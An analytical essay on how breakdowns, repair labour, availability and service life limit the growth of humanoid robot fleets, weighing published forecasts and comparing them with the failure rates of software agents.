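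Suppose that, across the whole production chain, each working robot builds one robot a year. The fleet's growth rate is then the robots built minus the robots worn out each year, per robot in the fleet. With 95% availability and a five-year life, the rate is 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, and the fleet doubles in 11 months. With 50% availability and an 18-month life, the rate is 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17, and the fleet shrinks by about 15% a year.

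| Robots built per working robot per year | 95% availability, five-year life | 50% availability, 18-month life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubles in 30 months | Halves in 20 months |
| 1 | Doubles in 11 months | Halves in 50 months |
| 3 | Doubles in 3 months | Doubles in 10 months |

A fleet can grow only if each robot builds more than one other before it is retired. If the unreliable robot builds one per year of working time, it builds 0.75 in its lifetime. If it builds three, the lifetime total is 2.25, and the fleet doubles in ten months even though half of it is out of action at any time. Poor reliability therefore prevents growth only if robots are also slow to build new ones.

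*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) derives the same threshold by treating robots as a population with births and deaths. In its baseline, people continue to organise production, and there are about four humanoids for every ten humans in 2100. If robots build more robots from 2050, adding a net 4% a year to their population, the two populations are equal in about 2090. The paper presents these as conditional scenarios, not forecasts.

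Service life could determine whether the number of robots grows. If each robot builds 0.14 robots a year and lasts ten years, the number grows by a net 4% a year. If each lasts seven years, net growth is about zero.

### Maintainers for a million robots

The next table applies the earlier technician formula to a million robots that each run 16 hours a day and take four hours to repair. The last column adds 15 minutes of cleaning and inspection per robot per day.

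| MTBF (hours) | Technicians for repairs | Technicians including daily care |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 333,000 | 365,000 |
| 140 | 57,000 | 88,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 32,000 |

The 24-hour row matches the field robots of 2004, and the 140-hour row matches Agility's service budget. Weekends, leave and travel would raise all these numbers. If the robots also needed remote help, a million of them would require about 125,000 assistants at Waymo's ratio of roughly one employee for every eight cars.

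A large country could train 88,000 technicians over several years. But if factories made a million robots every month, owners would need another 88,000 technicians every month, unless robots did the repairs or broke down much less often.

### What published forecasts assume

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that robot numbers could at first double in about a year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it. In one of its calculations, a humanoid costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, because robots "work day and night" and are twice as productive as an average labourer. The humanoid would pay for itself in five months, but Forethought lengthens the estimate because building factories quickly is expensive.

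The calculation leaves out breakdowns, upkeep and wear. If the robot worked only half the time and cost $33,000 a year to maintain, it would take 14 months to pay for itself. It would still be an excellent investment if it lasted five years, but if it lasted 18 months, it would earn a profit for only about four of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also starts from a $100,000 robot and puts the return at 200% a year.

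Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). Six weeks of continuous work is about 1,000 hours, and Figure's deployment at BMW lasted more hours than that. On these numbers, a robot's short working life is a smaller obstacle than getting one robot to do one person's work without help.

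Several forecasts give production or fleet size without a service life. AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has superintelligent AI directing the production of a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. It estimates that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year. One of its reference points is a car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This measures output but not how long the cars last. A million robots a month would sustain a fleet of 60 million if each robot lasted five years, but 24 million if each lasted two.

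AI Futures Project's later work has changed its dates more than its treatment of hardware. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automating coding sooner does not make gearboxes last longer, though it may bring forward the AI that designs better ones. The project's *AI 2040* is a recommended scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In it, treaties rather than wear restrict the robot fleet. Governments negotiate severe limits on robot production, but world output still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s.

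Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories under ordinary human management could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million. The tightest constraint they find is precision gearboxes. The world makes about three million planetary gearboxes a year and a humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for only 500,000 robots a year. They give no figures in their main text for the robots' service life, availability or repair labour.

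Replacement gearboxes would come from the same supply as those for new robots. If a fleet of one million humanoids needed all its planetary gearboxes replaced every two years, it would use three million a year, leaving none for new robots. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox production to grow at least fourfold by 2030, so replacements would slow the growth of the fleet but not stop it. Still, a forecast that allocates every gearbox to a new robot is too high.

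Morgan Stanley projects nearly one billion humanoids by 2050, according to *Media Monitor*. Zaccone and colleagues point out that such projections give only the net number of robots in use, not how many are built and retired. A billion robots would need 200 million replacements a year if each lasted five years, more than twice the number of cars the world makes annually. If each lasted two years, they would need 500 million.

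Morgan Stanley's US forecast has the number of humanoid robots in use rising from 51.6 million in 2048 to 62.7 million in 2050, a net gain of about 5.5 million a year. If a fifth of the fleet retired every year, factories would have to supply about 17 million robots a year to replace them and still meet the forecast. Goldman Sachs has forecast a humanoid market of $38 billion by 2035. A sales forecast is even harder to convert into a number of working robots, because robots that wear out sooner can raise sales through replacement orders.

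Todd explicitly includes repair costs in a calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?*. He assumes that a $10,000 robot lasts three years working 24 hours a day, and that maintenance costs a third of its price each year. Hardware and maintenance then cost about 80 cents an hour. Three years of continuous work is about 26,000 hours, which is close to the 30,000 hours ABB expects from the gearboxes of a small factory arm, but far longer than any working life yet published for a humanoid.

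Todd's maintenance budget of $3,300 a year would pay for fewer than seven repairs at $500 each, so the robot would need an MTBF of about 1,300 hours to stay within it. A technician's wages do not fall with the price of the robot, so setting maintenance as a percentage of that price understates the cost of maintaining cheap machines. At an MTBF of 140 hours, repairs alone would cost about $3.60 an hour. The total would be about five times Todd's figure but still far below a worker's wage in a rich country, provided the robot could do the work.

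Parts wear can also be affordable. The consulting firm Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use, yet projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour. It estimates that the hand system will cost about $1,400 per robot in 2035. Replacing it every year would add 34 cents an hour for a robot working two shifts a day. If the hand system cost ten times as much, yearly replacement would add $3.40 an hour, which alone exceeds the projected $2.

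Binder's estimate for the whole economy accounts for wear more systematically. The first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, takes its rates of equipment wear from official US data. He calculates how fast US industry could grow if robots did all the work and industry reinvested all its output, and finds a doubling time of about a year. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs at most about ten times as much per year of service, so short robot lifetimes alone would not overturn his result.

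Downtime could matter more, because it idles the equipment around the robot. Binder's growth rate depends on how fully industry uses its existing equipment. If ten robots work in series and each is available 95% of the time, the line runs about 60% of the time. The presses, conveyors and buildings stand idle the rest of the time, as they did on Jones's welding lines.

| Forecast | Availability | Service life | Repair labour or cost |
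|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | "day and night" | None stated | None stated |
| AI 2027 | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Denain and Rivière | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Binder | "around the clock" | Official US wear rates for equipment | None stated for robots |
| Todd | 24 hours a day | 3 years | A third of the price per year |

### Reasons to expect delay

Steve Newman's September 2026 essay lists what robots still lack. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip, but Newman reports that none has made them durable enough for heavy use. Some robot hands match human hands in one respect, such as the number of joints, but none combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Roland Berger's figure for the lifespan of robotic hands supports Newman's account.

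Most of Newman's list concerns competence, such as seeing, planning and reacting to surprises. He thinks wheels would ease some of the problems, since a wheeled robot can carry more weight and is less likely to fall. His argument is therefore strongest against general-purpose humanoids and weaker against machines built for one kind of work.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine.

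The hardware record roughly fits this rule, and factory arms took even longer. Their mean time between failures rose about a hundredfold between 1975 and 2019, by published estimates. The Hunter drone's mishap rate fell tenfold in about a decade. Software can improve much faster, as the grocery robot's did, though that robot started from a very low success rate.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly and firms must prove a system safe before using it where errors are dangerous. Driverless taxis partly support this view. Google had a prototype in 2014, and eleven years later Waymo's cars were serving streets near the museum that displays it (Fortune, 2025). But the service grew quickly once it worked, so a slow start is poor evidence that later growth will be slow.

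Companies that sell humanoids have also warned of delays. Jonathan Hurst of Agility estimates that robots will need ten years to do useful work in homes, according to *Media Monitor*. His caution is more credible because his company would gain from a more optimistic forecast. Elon Musk told analysts in July 2026 that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, would be the hardest product the company had ever tried to manufacture at scale, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Tesla was still installing the production lines. Manufacturing difficulties may therefore limit the size of the fleet before wear does.

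### Reasons the delay may be short

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether humanoid robots are of limited use because of "bad bodies" or "bad brains". She leans towards brains, as she does for self-driving cars. If she is right, progress in AI could make existing hardware useful quite suddenly. The record of interventions partly supports her, since many of the stoppages in forests, offices and city streets involved no broken part, though better software would not make the robots' joints last longer.

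AI engineers could work on the joints, but they would still have to wait for test machines to age. The delay matters more for a gearbox that should last five years than for parts that wear out in months, such as today's robot hands, because engineers can test several versions of those parts a year.

Robots that repair robots could remove the need for human technicians. If they matched people's four-hour repairs, a fleet with an MTBF of 140 hours would spend about 3% of its working time on repairs. In the earlier example, where each working robot builds one more a year and lasts five years, the fleet would still double in about 11 months. If each repair took robots ten times as long, the fleet would spend 29% of its working time on repairs and more robots would be out of action, so doubling would take 23 months.

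With an MTBF of 24 hours, those slow robots could not keep up with their own repairs. Robots therefore have to become fairly reliable before they can maintain each other. Repair is also among the harder jobs to automate, because faults vary and a technician may have to free a stuck bolt in a tight space. Newman lists repairing an engine among the tasks that true autonomy will require. Swappable limbs would make robots easier to repair. Amazon and Waymo, which run two of the largest fleets, still rely on people for repairs.

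Learning from a large fleet speeds up software fixes much more than hardware fixes, which somebody still has to install on each robot.

Binder's case for redesigned workplaces has more evidence. Production needs dexterity partly because engineers designed it for human hands. A robot with a screwdriver built into its arm does not need to hold one. Factory arms and Amazon's warehouse robots already depend on surroundings designed for machines.

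Redesign takes time and can go wrong. In the 1980s, General Motors planned a "lights-out" factory, one without workers, in Saginaw, Michigan. The Economist reports that costs ran far over budget and that GM eventually closed it. Tesla ran into similar trouble in 2018 with much better robots. A redesigned factory needs spare capacity and ways to route work around a broken machine. Redesign also gives up the main advantage of a humanoid robot, that the owner does not have to rebuild the workplace.

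Owners could also avoid repair by using cheap machines and throwing them away when they break. Forethought's podcast with Binder discusses why disposable infrastructure would be preferable in a fast-growing economy. If the fleet doubles every year, today's robots will make up only an eighth of it after three years, even if they all survive, so paying extra for a ten-year life would make little sense. Ukraine's use of drones shows that this approach can work in war, but a disposable robot on a building site could still injure someone if it failed while carrying a beam.

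These arguments are more convincing for mines, warehouses and new factories, where the owner controls the surroundings, than for homes and public streets. If most of the supply chain for building robots is in sites the owner controls, physical production could expand quickly while home robots remained unreliable.

### Why a failed digital task costs less

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, also fail partway through long jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of software tasks that agents can complete, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant failure rate. This is the survival formula used for machines in another form:

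Chance of success = 0.5^(task length / length at which the agent succeeds half the time)

An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute.

Later evidence fits Ord's formula less well. In November 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, with wide uncertainty. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which would give the model an 80% chance on tasks of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate for 80% was only 27 minutes. The model therefore did worse on short tasks, relative to long ones, than the formula predicts. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in kind, so an agent may complete some nearly every time and others hardly ever.

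Newer agents complete much longer tasks, but forecasters still cannot infer an agent's success rate on routine work from the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They have even less basis for applying METR's results to robots, because its tasks do not include worn gears, flat batteries or waits for spare parts.

An unreliable agent can still be useful if somebody can easily check its work. Suppose it completes a programming task half the time, and an automatic test identifies correct programs. Seven independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. The owner can run all seven at once, keep one that passes and delete the rest, wasting only computing time. Extra attempts help less if the failures share a cause, such as a misleading instruction.

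Software also recovers from failures faster than robots do. A software agent that crashes once an hour and restarts in ten seconds is available 99.7% of the time, while a robot that stops after every hour of work and waits ten minutes for a person is available 86% of the time. If the robot stops in a narrow aisle and blocks ten others for those ten minutes, the warehouse loses another 100 robot-minutes. A driverless car that stops in a road also delays other road users.

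The contrast between digital and physical work has exceptions. Rerunning a task does not undo a payment to the wrong person or restore a file deleted without a backup, and an agent that controls a power station can do physical damage. But a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often an error happens, whether it can be reversed and who has to deal with it. For most office work, these factors favour rapid deployment at a success rate that would be unacceptable on a factory floor.

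### What a forecaster should ask for

The most useful figure for a forecaster is working hours between interventions, where interventions include remote help and resets as well as repairs of broken parts, and working hours exclude time on a charger. A forecaster also needs the list of interventions, because a fleet with many ten-second requests needs different staff from one with a few three-day repairs. Waymo's quarterly stoppage figures for California come close to this standard for long stops, and Waymo reports them because a regulator requires it. Agility has published its total operating hours but not its failures.

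Forecasters should take the number of technicians per machine from the payroll of a working site and include contractors, cleaners and remote staff. The manufacturer's engineers often look after early robots for free, so a customer's own staffing may understate the labour needed. A year of operation without those engineers is much better evidence than a month-long trial.

Estimates of service life have to come from machines that have been retired. If the oldest robot is 18 months old, a five-year life is an assumption, however large the fleet. The forecaster should ask how many robots of each age remain in service, how many have had major parts replaced, and whether the retired ones wore out or were replaced by a newer model. Until those numbers exist, a forecast of fleet size should give results for at least two service lives, such as two and five years.

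Cost per working hour combines these measures:

Cost per working hour = (price / life in years + yearly upkeep) / (scheduled hours per year × availability) + cost of human help per hour

Suppose a $30,000 robot lasts three years, costs $15,000 a year to maintain and is available for 85% of the 4,160 hours in a year of two-shift operation. Hardware and maintenance come to about $7 per working hour. If the robot also needs three minutes of help an hour from somebody who costs $30 an hour, the total is about $8.60. If it works at half a person's speed, the owner pays about $17 for the work a person does in an hour. Doubling the robot's speed would reduce that cost more than eliminating its purchase price would.
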